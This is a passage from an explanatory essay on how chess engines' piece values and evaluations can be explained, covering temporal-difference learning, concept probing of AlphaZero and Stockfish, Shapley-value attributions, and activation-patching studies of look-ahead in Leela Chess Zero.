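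Beal and Smith (1997) used this method to learn the values of the chess pieces, and Smith (1999), in *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains*, describes the experiments in detail. The evaluation contained nothing except five weights, for the pawn, knight, bishop, rook and queen. At each turn the program searched ahead and found the best line for both sides. It scored the position at the end of that line with a weighted sum of the leads in each type of piece, v, and used the logistic curve to turn the score into a predicted chance of winning,

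P = 1/(1 + e^(−v)).

The program used the position at the end of the line because the score came from there, so it did not credit the queen's weight for a lead that the opponent was about to win back.

At the end of the game, the program changed each weight w by

Δw = α · Σₜ (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) · Σₖ≤ₜ λ^(t−k) · Pₖ(1 − Pₖ)cₖ.

Here Pₜ is the prediction at turn t, except that the actual result (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss) replaces the last prediction. cₖ is the lead in the relevant piece at turn k, and Pₖ(1 − Pₖ)cₖ measures how much a small change in the weight would have changed that turn's prediction. The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustments, and λ determines how much earlier predictions count in each adjustment. Beal and Smith used α = 0.05 and λ = 0.95.

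Suppose the queen's weight is 1, White is a queen ahead at two successive turns with everything else level, and White then wins. Both predictions were 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 0.731, so the only change is from 0.731 to 1 at the end of the game. Each prediction has a sensitivity of 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197, and the earlier one counts 0.95 times as much as the later one. The weight therefore rises by 0.05 × 0.269 × (0.197 + 0.95 × 0.197) = 0.005. If White had lost, it would have fallen by 0.014.

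These changes cancel out if White wins 73.1% of such games and loses the rest. If White wins more often than that, the weight and the predicted chance rise until the prediction matches the share of games that White wins. In one of Beal and Smith's runs, the pawn's weight settled at 0.60 and the queen's at 6.61. With everything else level, those weights give a player who is a pawn ahead a 65% chance of winning, and a player who is a queen ahead a 99.9% chance. The ratio of the two weights makes the queen worth 11 pawns.

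At λ = 0, this method moves each prediction only towards the next one. At λ = 1, it moves every prediction in the game towards the final result. This is the same as reducing the squared error between the predictions and the result, which is how a value network is trained.

### What Beal and Smith's program learned

All five weights started at 1, so the program at first valued a queen the same as a pawn. It learned only from games against itself, choosing at random between moves that its search rated equal. The researchers ran the experiment five times at each of six search depths. Depth is counted in single moves by one player, and the program searched beyond the set depth to follow any captures. The main runs, at depth 4, lasted 10,000 games each.

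The learned values ranked the pieces in their usual order within a few hundred games. The researchers tested the final values in matches of 2,000 games between two copies of the program, one using the learned values and the other the textbook values of 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9.

| Search depth | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen | Score against textbook values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.86 | 2.11 | 3.34 | 7.26 | 54% |
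| 2 | 2.75 | 3.52 | 4.84 | 11.04 | 54% |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.31 | 3.88 | 8.08 | 60% |
| 4 | 2.72 | 3.38 | 4.97 | 11.49 | 59% |
| 5 | 2.14 | 2.49 | 4.06 | 8.11 | 63% |
| 6 | 2.91 | 3.49 | 5.08 | 10.68 | 62% |

Programs using the learned values won at every depth, by margins too large to be due to chance. Smith cautions that these values might not be the best for a program that also evaluates the placement of the pieces.

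The table is good evidence for the causal view. The rules of chess and the learning method are the same in every row, but the queen is worth about 8 pawns when the search depth is odd and about 11 when it is even. Smith suggests that a fixed-depth search is biased for or against the player to move, depending on who makes the last move in each line. Someone who knew the rules of chess but not the search depth could not predict which value the program would learn.

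### KnightCap

In *KnightCap*, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (1999) used nearly the same method for a much larger evaluation, which also had weights for such things as castling and doubled pawns. They started their program, KnightCap, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop 4, a rook 6 and a queen 12, and set every other weight to zero. It then played people and other programs on a public chess server. Its rating rose from about 1650, the level of an average club player, to 2150 in 308 games over three days.

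Small decisions about training affected what KnightCap could learn. A program's position often improves because its opponent has blundered, and the researchers did not want KnightCap to learn to expect blunders. They therefore ignored any rise in its evaluation unless it had predicted the opponent's move.

The starting weights also mattered. When the researchers initially set every weight to the value of a pawn, KnightCap's rating rose only from about 1250 to 1550 in more than 1,000 games. On a second server, the program seemed to do better starting from a full set of hand-chosen weights (peak rating 2632) than from piece values alone (2575), but the researchers described these figures as very noisy. They did not know whether the effect of the starting point would disappear with enough games.

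In another experiment, KnightCap learned from 600 games against itself, then scored only 11% in 100 games against the version that had learned on the server. Baxter and colleagues concluded that self-play was less effective, partly because a program that always chooses the same move in the same position plays many similar games. Smith replied that the problem was the lack of random variation, which Beal and Smith's experiments had included. The two experiments don't settle the disagreement, because one program learned five weights and the other learned many more. But both sides agreed that the weights depend on which games the program learns from, as the causal view predicts.

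### The circularity of self-play

When a program learns from its own games, its weights are both a result and a cause of the training. They determine which moves it plays, the moves affect who wins, and the results determine the new weights. A program that assigns a low value to its queen will give it up for little in return, so its games will contain few examples of what a well-used queen can do.

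According to Baxter and colleagues, temporal-difference learning is guaranteed to reach nearly the best weights if the evaluation is linear and the moves do not depend on the weights. There is no such guarantee if the moves do depend on the weights, as they always do in self-play.

In a simple model with invented numbers, a program that plays with a queen value of q uses the results of its games to estimate a new value of 6 + 0.4q. If it starts at 1, it gets 6.4 after one round of games, then 8.56, 9.42 and 9.77, gradually approaching 10. If it starts at 20, it gets 14, 11.6 and 10.64, also approaching 10. At 10, the new estimate equals the current value, since 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 10.

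In this model the circularity is harmless because the starting value does not affect the final one. But if the suggested value depended on q in a more complicated way, there could be several stable values, and the one a program reached would depend on its starting value. Beal and Smith's program started with a queen worth one pawn, and five runs at depth 4 with different random choices ended with values between 11.0 and 12.8. This agreement is reassuring, but every run started from the same weights, so the runs did not test whether other starting weights lead to similar values.

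The circle also limits what the training can explain. In the model, the final value of 10 follows from the numbers 6 and 0.4, which describe how results respond to the way the program plays. Training reveals this response but does not create it. To explain why the queen's value settled at 10 and not at 5, we need facts about chess that explain why games played with a given value turn out as they do.

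### A complete recipe for AlphaZero

AlphaZero is the strongest case for the causal view, because its training used no outside data. In principle, as ARC notes, a short program and a random seed completely determine the trained network. The program contains the rules of the game and the learning algorithm, and the seed fixes every random choice, including the starting weights and the random moves in self-play. Anyone who ran the program with the same seed would get a network with the same weights.

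Unlike the random table, AlphaZero has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short training recipe generates its millions of weights. The recipe fully explains how AlphaZero values the queen, so that value is not a brute fact.

But a training recipe can be just as complete when the result is useless. Suppose the program ignored who won each game and trained the network on coin tosses instead. It would be about as short, and together with its seed it would still determine every weight, but the evaluations would be worthless. Smith did something similar with real games by having the program learn from moves chosen at random. After 10,000 games it had learned no useful piece values, even though every weight had a full causal history.

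A defender of the view could reply that the recipes are different. AlphaZero's training reduces the error in predicting results, so it is no surprise that it predicts them well. This is a fair explanation of why the weights ended up close to the best available predictor, but it doesn't explain why that predictor values a queen at about nine pawns and a rook at about five. Droste and Fürnkranz found with three chess variants that the same kind of training produces different piece values under different rules. Someone who had only the recipe would have to run it to learn the values, and then play more games to find out whether they were any good.

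ARC suggests that a fuller description of AlphaZero might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. The shortest is the training recipe, which takes as long to run as the training did. A longer program might contain some of what the network had learned and so reach the same evaluations with less work. ARC calls these ideas half-baked and has no non-trivial example that it fully understands. Still, the proposal identifies a shortcoming of the recipe, which determines all the facts about the network but takes a great deal of computation to yield them.

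The causal view fully explains why a particular program has a particular weight. It can also explain what the rules of chess alone cannot, such as why Beal and Smith's queen was worth 8 pawns at one search depth and 11 at the next. But it cannot establish that nothing further explains the number, because in some cases there is a simple further reason. Smith also trained a program for shogi, in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. In shogi, a promoted pawn, a promoted lance and a promoted knight all move in the same way. Yet at all four search depths Smith tried, the promoted pawn received the highest value of the three.

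Smith warns that promotions were rare and that some of these values may not have settled, but offers a reason for the difference. A captured piece loses its promotion, so an opponent who takes a promoted pawn gains only a pawn, while one who takes a promoted knight gains a knight. The promoted pawn is therefore safer to risk. If that is right, the gap should shrink under a rule that removed captured pieces from the game, and a player could predict this without training another program.

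## The view that human concepts explain the evaluation

Smith's explanation of the promoted pawn uses only ideas that every shogi player already has, such as what an opponent gains from a capture. According to the view that human concepts explain an evaluation, every good explanation uses only such ideas. If a program prefers White's position, someone should be able to say how much of the preference comes from material, mobility, king safety and so on. The explanation is complete once these terms account for the program's score.

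Hand-written evaluations pass this test easily, because programmers built them from such terms. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) lists 13 terms in the hand-written evaluation that Stockfish 14.1 still contained alongside its network. The evaluation is the sum of those terms. A value network has no such list, so researchers have searched for the concepts in networks' internal activity and tried to rebuild the networks' outputs from them.

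### Looking for concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a good test case because it was trained without human games. Other networks that seemed to contain human concepts had learned from photographs or text that people made, and often from categories that people chose.

McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. The function for the bishop pair gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise, while the one for mobility gives a score. They took many of their concepts from the hand-written evaluation of Stockfish 8 and added 116 of their own, such as forks, pins and contested files.

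AlphaZero's network passes a position through 20 blocks of layers, and each block produces 16,384 numbers, called activations. To find out how much a block's activations z reveal about a concept c, the researchers trained a probe of the form

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

to predict c. They chose the weights to minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large weights, which made the probe rely on few activations. They trained it on 100,000 positions from human games, without changing the network, and tested it on up to 30,000 others. The score was

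r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c̄ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts they used the share of correct answers, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.

They repeated this for every concept, after every block, at many points in a million-step training run. For comparison, they trained probes on the raw board and on an untrained network. The board already contains all the information about a position, so a higher score after a later block means that the network has put that information into a form that a simple formula can use.

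For many concepts, the scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps. With more training, they rose quickly over the early blocks and levelled off, typically by the tenth. From 64,000 steps onwards, a probe after the tenth block could predict Stockfish 8's total score with an r² above 0.75. Probes could also detect with high accuracy whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network must itself do some lookahead.

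Other concepts were harder to find. Probes did badly on several that involve pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. After about 100,000 training steps, the probes also got worse at reading Stockfish's material score from the later blocks. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses this information early and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

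Among the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off, its prediction was too favourable to White in 12, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish keeps searching until an exchange is over, so its evaluation doesn't need to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, so its network's evaluation does need to account for the capture. A concept taken from one program may therefore fit another badly because the two divide the work between search and evaluation differently.

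### Rebuilding the evaluation from concepts

A successful probe does not show that the network uses a concept, so McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value output directly from the concepts, with the formula

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b).

They first modelled the network's output using only the differences in the number of each type of piece, with the same formula that Tomašev and colleagues fitted to the results of AlphaZero's games. After about 128,000 training steps, the fitted weights, divided by the pawn's weight, were close to the conventional piece values.

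The researchers minimised the absolute error because they found that squared error underestimated the piece weights. If they judged this by comparing the weights with the conventional values, the agreement with those values is weaker evidence than it looks. But the choice of error may not matter much. When Pálsson and Björnsson tried both kinds on Stockfish's network, squared error gave slightly lower piece values, but both sets were close to the conventional ones.

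McGrath and colleagues then replaced the piece counts with six broader concepts from Stockfish: material, imbalance (which includes the bishop pair), mobility, king safety, threats and space. In the 2021 version of their study, material began to predict the value output at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000. The version published in 2022 covers three training runs and detects smaller effects. In that version, the weights for material and space were already clearly different from zero at 2,000 steps. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility became so only after 8,000 steps and did not grow much until 32,000.

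Before he knew any of these results, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training and saw much the same order. He thought the version from 16,000 steps had only a crude understanding of material, and it lost all 100 of its games against the version from 32,000 steps. In his view, the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. The concepts therefore describe part of how AlphaZero's play developed, as well as its evaluations.

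Much of the network remains undescribed. McGrath and colleagues also broke each block's activations down into 36 recurring patterns without using human concepts. Some patterns were easy to recognise, such as one that counted how many enemy pieces could move to each square, but most of those in the later blocks were not.

### Dividing the credit between concepts

Stockfish 14.1 had both a hand-written evaluation and an NNUE network, which let Pálsson and Björnsson compare them on 100,000 positions. They report that the best linear combination of the hand-written concepts explained less than half of the variation in the network's evaluations.

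The weights in such a regression are a poor guide to how much each concept matters, because concepts overlap. A player with more pieces usually has more legal moves as well, so material and mobility can predict much of the same advantage. Pálsson and Björnsson divided the credit using Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. Suppose that n contributors produce something together and that F(S) is what a group S would produce alone. The Shapley value of contributor i is

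φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [F(S and i) − F(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that does not include i, and |S| is the size of the group. If the contributors join one at a time in a random order, the first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S join before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount that i adds on joining.

For example, suppose that a bishop is worth 3 pawns alone and two bishops are worth 6.5 together. A bishop adds 3 if it is counted first and 6.5 − 3 = 3.5 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3.25. The other bishop gets the same value, and the two add up to 6.5. Removing either bishop lowers the pair's value by 3.5, so values measured by removal add up to 7, which is more than the pair is worth.

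In Pálsson and Björnsson's comparison the contributors are concepts, and F(S) is the r² of a regression that uses only the concepts in S.

| Concept | Network | Hand-written evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Whether the ending is hard to win | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
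| The other seven together | 0.013 | 0.038 |

The values in each column should add up to the r² of the regression on all 13 concepts. The second column adds up to 1.00, as it must for an evaluation that is the sum of those concepts. The first adds up to 0.75, which conflicts with the statement that the concepts explain less than half of the network's variation. Whichever figure is right, the concepts leave at least a quarter of the variation unexplained.

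King safety shows the largest relative drop among the main concepts, but the network does not seem to neglect the king. Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where the network and Stockfish's hand-written evaluation disagreed about which side had a clear advantage. The hand-written evaluation often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, and the network was more realistic. They concluded that the network had found a better way to judge king safety than Stockfish's formula.

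A defender of human concepts can therefore blame the formulas for the missing quarter or more, arguing that players mean something subtler by "king safety" than Stockfish's programmers wrote down and that a better definition might fit the network well. That may be true, but if researchers can keep revising a concept's definition until it matches the network, a poor match will never count against the view. For a fair test, they would have to fix the definition first, perhaps by asking strong players to rate king safety in a set of positions.

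### Concepts that are easy to read but matter little

Probing studies often treat a successful probe as a sign that the concept is important to the network. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, tested this by training Stockfish networks on positions that excluded a particular concept. To exclude the bishop pair, for instance, they discarded every position in which only one player had both bishops. Each restricted network played 9,000 games against one trained on all the positions, and they used the loss of playing strength to measure how much the concept mattered.

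| Concept missing from the training positions | Loss in rating points |
|---|---|
| Only one player has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one player has two bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one player has two rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one player has two knights | 10.0 |
| Each player has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

The researchers invented the last concept as one that should not matter, and its effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

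They then probed the unrestricted network for the same six concepts. Linear probe accuracy correlated at 0.69 with the loss of rating points. Probes detected the queen most accurately and the five pawns least accurately, but they detected the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, even though the bishop pair mattered about twice as much. The probe results alone therefore could not show which of the two pairs Stockfish relied on more.

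A better guide was how much a probe's accuracy fell when the network was trained without the concept. For a probe that was itself a small neural network, this drop correlated at 0.92 with the loss of strength. But six concepts are very few for estimating a correlation, and discarding positions may remove other useful things that tend to occur in them. The method also takes a lot of computation, since every concept requires training a new network.

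Linear probes can also miss information that is known to be present. In a separate experiment, Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then reconstruct it, which it did almost perfectly. The 32 numbers must therefore have encoded whether White had a queen. Yet as training went on, a linear probe became worse at detecting the queen from those numbers, while a neural-network probe tracked it more accurately. The low scores for some concepts in AlphaZero may have a similar cause.

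One of the restricted networks had never seen a position in which only one player had a queen, yet it valued the queen at only about half a pawn less than the others did. It presumably learned most of the queen's value from other positions, such as those where one player had two queens and the other had one. So the concept "only one player has a queen" accounts for little of the queen's nine-pawn value, even though it is easy to read and important for playing strength.

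### Dividing a score among the pieces

Shapley values can also divide the evaluation of a single position among the pieces on the board. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) does this with SHAP, a widely used method for calculating Shapley values for machine-learning models. The paper treats every piece except the kings as a contributor and lets F(S) be White's chance of winning when only the kings and the pieces in S remain. It converts Stockfish's score s, in centipawns, to this probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−0.00368s)). A position with only the kings is a draw, which counts as 0.5.

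In one example White has rooks on e4 and e3, and Black has a queen. There are eight ways to keep or remove the three pieces:

| White's rooks | White's chance with the black queen | White's chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 50% | 99.7% |
| Only e4 | 27.7% | 98.3% |
| Only e3 | 28.3% | 98% |
| Neither | 1.7% | 50% |

The queen lowers White's chance by 49.7, 70.6, 69.7 and 48.3 percentage points, from the top row to the bottom. The formula weights the top and bottom rows by one third each and the middle rows by one sixth each, so the queen's value is −56 points. Each rook gets +28. The three values cancel out, so White's chance stays at the starting 50% and the position is level. Tang and colleagues' removal method would compare only the two entries in the top row.

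The same table shows a weakness. In the bottom row, where the rooks are gone, the queen is worth 48.3 points. A rook alone on e4 is also worth 48.3 points, because either piece is enough to win against a bare king. The value of a piece on its own is therefore the same for a rook and a queen, yet it has a weight of one third for every piece. It contributes about 16 of the queen's 56 points and about 16 of each rook's 28. A similar effect probably lowers the queen's value in Tang and colleagues' data, and averaging over more positions does not remove it.

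Shapley values reflect differences between pieces that a fixed table of piece values leaves out. In one of Spinnato's endings, a white rook with open lines gets 0.56 and a black rook hemmed in by pawns gets 0.32. In another position, a white pawn on f4 counts in Black's favour because it blocks checkmates that White would have in some of the positions used in the calculation, where other pieces have been removed. Those positions may never occur in the game, and Spinnato warns that a piece's Shapley value is not the change in the evaluation that would follow from removing it.

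The method also has practical limits. It cannot value a king, even in a position from a tournament game where the best move was a quiet king move. Each additional piece doubles the number of combinations, and Spinnato suggests a limit of about 14 pieces besides the kings, for which the calculation takes around five minutes. The starting position has 30 such pieces and so more than a billion combinations. Stockfish would need over three years to evaluate them at a tenth of a second each.

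### What a weight or a share leaves out

Suppose a regression on AlphaZero's value output gives the queen a weight of nine pawns. Training had already pushed that output towards the average result of AlphaZero's games, and the regression averages it again over positions with the same material. The weight therefore summarizes how much a queen was worth in those games. It is useful evidence that the network learned the pattern, but it does not explain why an extra queen is worth that much. If the rules changed so that queens were worth seven pawns, the same regression would return seven.

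Broader concepts have a similar problem. Stockfish's material score adds up piece values that its developers chose and tuned. Anyone who explains an evaluation by saying that most of it comes from material takes for granted the values that needed explaining.

Shapley values always add up to the score, whether or not the score is right. Spinnato applied the method to a position from a 2018 game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. Stockfish gave White a 91% chance of winning, and Leela Chess Zero gave 67%. White's rook on f6 raised Stockfish's score for White considerably more than Black's queen lowered it, while the two pieces had about equally large effects on Leela's score. Each set of values fully accounts for its own engine's score, but the values don't help a player decide which engine to believe.

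Human concepts can explain more when they include a reason for the evaluation as well as a share of it. Spinnato compares two endings of bishop against knight. In the first, the bishop gets the higher value because it can switch quickly from one side of the board to the other. In the second, the knight does, because the bishop's own pawns block it. Both explanations are good, but the calculation produced only the values, and Spinnato added the reasons from knowledge of chess.

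The bishop pair is another example. Kaufman gives it a half-pawn bonus, which can be explained by the two bishops standing on opposite colours. This explanation is testable, because it implies that two bishops on the same colour, which is possible after a pawn promotes to a bishop, should get no such bonus. But it does not explain why the bonus is half a pawn rather than a quarter. Concepts of this kind often explain whether an evaluation should rise or fall, but seldom by how much.

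### Explanations for people who want to play better

Defenders of the view can reply that this asks too much. Most people who want an evaluation explained are players, coaches or commentators. They want to predict how the engine will evaluate the next position and to choose better moves. A rule such as "a queen is worth nine pawns" helps them do both, and few of them would play better if someone derived that value from the rules of chess.

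An explanation has to predict the program's evaluations, and it also has to be something a person can learn and apply. Prediction alone is too weak a standard because a second network trained to copy AlphaZero could predict its evaluations very accurately but would be just as hard to understand.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can teach to another and that helps the learner solve a task. They do not assume that people already have the concept. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), argues that most interpretability research tries to force a machine's knowledge into existing human terms.

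The researchers looked for concepts in the choices that AlphaZero made during search. When it preferred one line of play to another, they looked for a set of weights w on the network's activations such that

w · z⁺ₜ ≥ w · z⁻ₜ at every turn t,

where z⁺ₜ are the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ₜ those along the rejected one. Of all the weights that met this condition, they took those with the smallest total size. They used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, because they wanted ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training. As a check, Schut and colleagues applied a similar method to concepts with known labels. On new positions the conditions held about 99% of the time for simple concepts about pieces, but only about 76% of the time for concepts from Stockfish.

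Two filters then reduced the list. The first used an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions illustrating a concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept only concepts that activations from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce more accurately than activations from human games, and removed 27.1% of the rest.

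Finally, Schut and colleagues tried to teach the remaining concepts to four leading grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
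| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and did worse on 2. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept because it had only four participants, and they add that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to rule this out. The researchers did make such a comparison when they taught the earlier versions of AlphaZero, which improved much more with examples of a concept than with random positions.

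The results support the reply about teaching, but they count against the claim that existing human concepts are enough. In one puzzle, AlphaZero provokes a small weakness in front of Black's king and later gives up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which by the usual count is nine points for six. The grandmaster chose a natural developing move instead. The researchers could describe the concept behind the puzzle only roughly, as using tactical threats to improve piece placement, and they say this may not capture it fully. The grandmaster nevertheless went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

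The study taught grandmasters to choose AlphaZero's moves, which is a different task from explaining its evaluations. It also marked their answers against AlphaZero's judgement, so if AlphaZero were wrong about a certain kind of position, a student who learned the same mistake would get a higher score. This is a small risk for a player, since AlphaZero is much stronger than any human. It matters more to someone who wants to know whether an evaluation is right, because a student could succeed at copying the program whether the evaluation was right or wrong.

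## The view that the computation inside the network explains the evaluation

A grandmaster can learn to copy AlphaZero's moves without learning how AlphaZero arrives at them. On the view that the computation inside the network explains the evaluation, that grandmaster still lacks the explanation. To provide it, a researcher has to find the parts of the network that produce a score, then change those parts and show that the score changes as expected, which a successful probe alone does not do.

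With Shannon's formula, this only means changing the queen's value from 9 to another number. In a large network, researchers have to find the relevant parts by experiment. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) points out that chess suits this work because every position has a known list of legal moves and strong engines can check the network's answers.

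Most of the experiments use a version of the Leela Chess Zero (Leela) network that has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It is a transformer, the design that language models also use, and it keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which carry information between squares. For every position, each head calculates 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares, that determine how much information passes between them.

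The last layer feeds two small output networks. The policy output scores a move using only the numbers for the squares the piece leaves and lands on. The value output combines the numbers for all 64 squares into probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The two outputs share 15 layers, so a finding about how Leela chooses moves may also apply to how it evaluates positions, but researchers have to check this separately.

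### Activation patching

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether Leela's network considers future moves when it runs once, without its usual search. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela chooses the knight move because of the later rook move, information about h4 should affect its choice.

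They tested this with activation patching, which replaces some of the network's internal numbers with numbers from a different position:

1. Run the network on the original position and record the probability p that it gives to the correct move.
2. Make a small change to the position that turns the correct move into a bad one. Run the network on this "corrupted" position and save its internal activity.
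3. Run the network on the original position again, but after one chosen layer, replace the numbers for one square with the saved numbers for that square.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and measure how far the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), have fallen.
5. Repeat this for every square and every layer.

A large fall means that the chosen square, at that layer, held information about the original position that the rest of the network needed.

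The result depends on how the position is corrupted. If the two positions differed in many ways, almost every number in the network would differ, and patching would not isolate anything. Jenner and colleagues therefore made a single change to each position, adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept changes that cut Leela's probability for the correct move to below 10% but barely affected a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters. This selects details whose importance is hard to recognise at a glance.

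### Evidence that Leela looks ahead

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the player's moves a probability of at least 50%, the weak network gave each of them at most 10%, and the opponent's reply was easy to predict. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example, counting Black's reply as the second move) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the corrupted square and the square where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

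One attention head, number 12 in layer 12, had a much larger average effect than any other. It often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square, where the policy output can use it. Jenner and colleagues cut this connection by setting one of the head's 4,096 weights to zero. The log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

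They also found 78 heads whose connections resemble the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When they stopped heads of the relevant type from passing on information from the third move's square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. A probe identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

Together these experiments are good evidence that information about a future move affects Leela's choice. They do not fully describe the computation, as Jenner and colleagues acknowledge, and they cover an unusual set of positions. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. Before filtering, the figure was only 47%.

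Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Head 12 in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's square and the third move went elsewhere. When all three moves went to different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh seemed close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. In 609 puzzles with two promising lines, disrupting the squares of one line often made Leela switch to the other, so the network seems to consider more than one line at a time.

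### Calculation or pattern recognition

The blogger p.b. (2024) argued in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that Leela might instead have memorised patterns that span several moves. A network could learn that a certain arrangement of pieces favours a knight sacrifice if a rook can later reach h4. Patching h4 would then disrupt the pattern even if the network never searched through the moves.

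If Leela chooses the first move of a forced mate because it has found the mate, its value output should also predict a win. p.b. collected 193,704 composed chess problems, which look unlike ordinary games, and reduced them to 1,895 with only one winning move. Leela chose the right first move in just over half of these. But in the mating problems it solved, its average predicted chance of winning was only about 40%, against about 30% in those it failed. It solved longer mates more often than shorter ones. When White was far behind in material, its predicted chance of winning fell to nearly zero, even in problems it solved.

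A researcher on the original study replied that these problems were probably too hard. Leela might have found many of the first moves because they looked natural, without detecting why they worked. The original study had tried to exclude such cases by discarding puzzles that the weak network could solve. The researcher also conceded that look-ahead might account for only a small part of Leela's strength, and that most of its parameters probably store knowledge and patterns. p.b. accepted that the results were compatible with a mixture of pattern recognition and some look-ahead.

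Later figures partly support the reply. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied a similar filter to Lichess puzzles. In the puzzles that Leela solved, the average predicted chance of winning was 63.0%. That is well above p.b.'s 40%, but still low for a network that had reliably worked out a winning line.

The dispute affects how much a circuit (a set of connected parts that performs some task) can explain. If Leela has a general procedure for following moves, one description covers untested positions too. If it has thousands of separate patterns, a researcher who understands one still has to find the rest. The patching results fit either possibility, since both make the future move's square important.

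### Solutions that the network finds and discards

Even a well-understood circuit may not determine the output. In a study that first appeared as *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens, which shows the move the network would choose at a given layer. They switched off the contributions of all later layers and passed what remained to the policy output.

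In many puzzles, the correct move was the first choice in some middle layer but not in the final output. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and Leela's final choice was a quiet move in 68.3%. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described was still present. Patching the third move's square had an unusually large effect, and probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

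Sandmann and colleagues suspected that later layers favour safe play. To test this, they estimated the direction in the network's activity that made its moves reduce the opponent's threats more, as measured by a term in Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation. Shifting layer 13's activity in the opposite direction recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with this change but failed 129 that it had solved before.

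This is causal evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the mistakes, though it may not be the only cause. The same push also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that Leela had not solved at any layer. The push therefore seems to help with attacking puzzles in general, as well as restoring solutions the network had found and then discarded.

The training objective does not explain the mistakes either. When the researchers ran the search that supplies Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average. A defender of the computational view can argue that someone who knew only the training recipe would have expected the right move, and would have had to look inside the network to learn why it played another. But the example also raises the standard for an explanation, because a researcher who finds a circuit that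 favours a move must also find whatever works against it.

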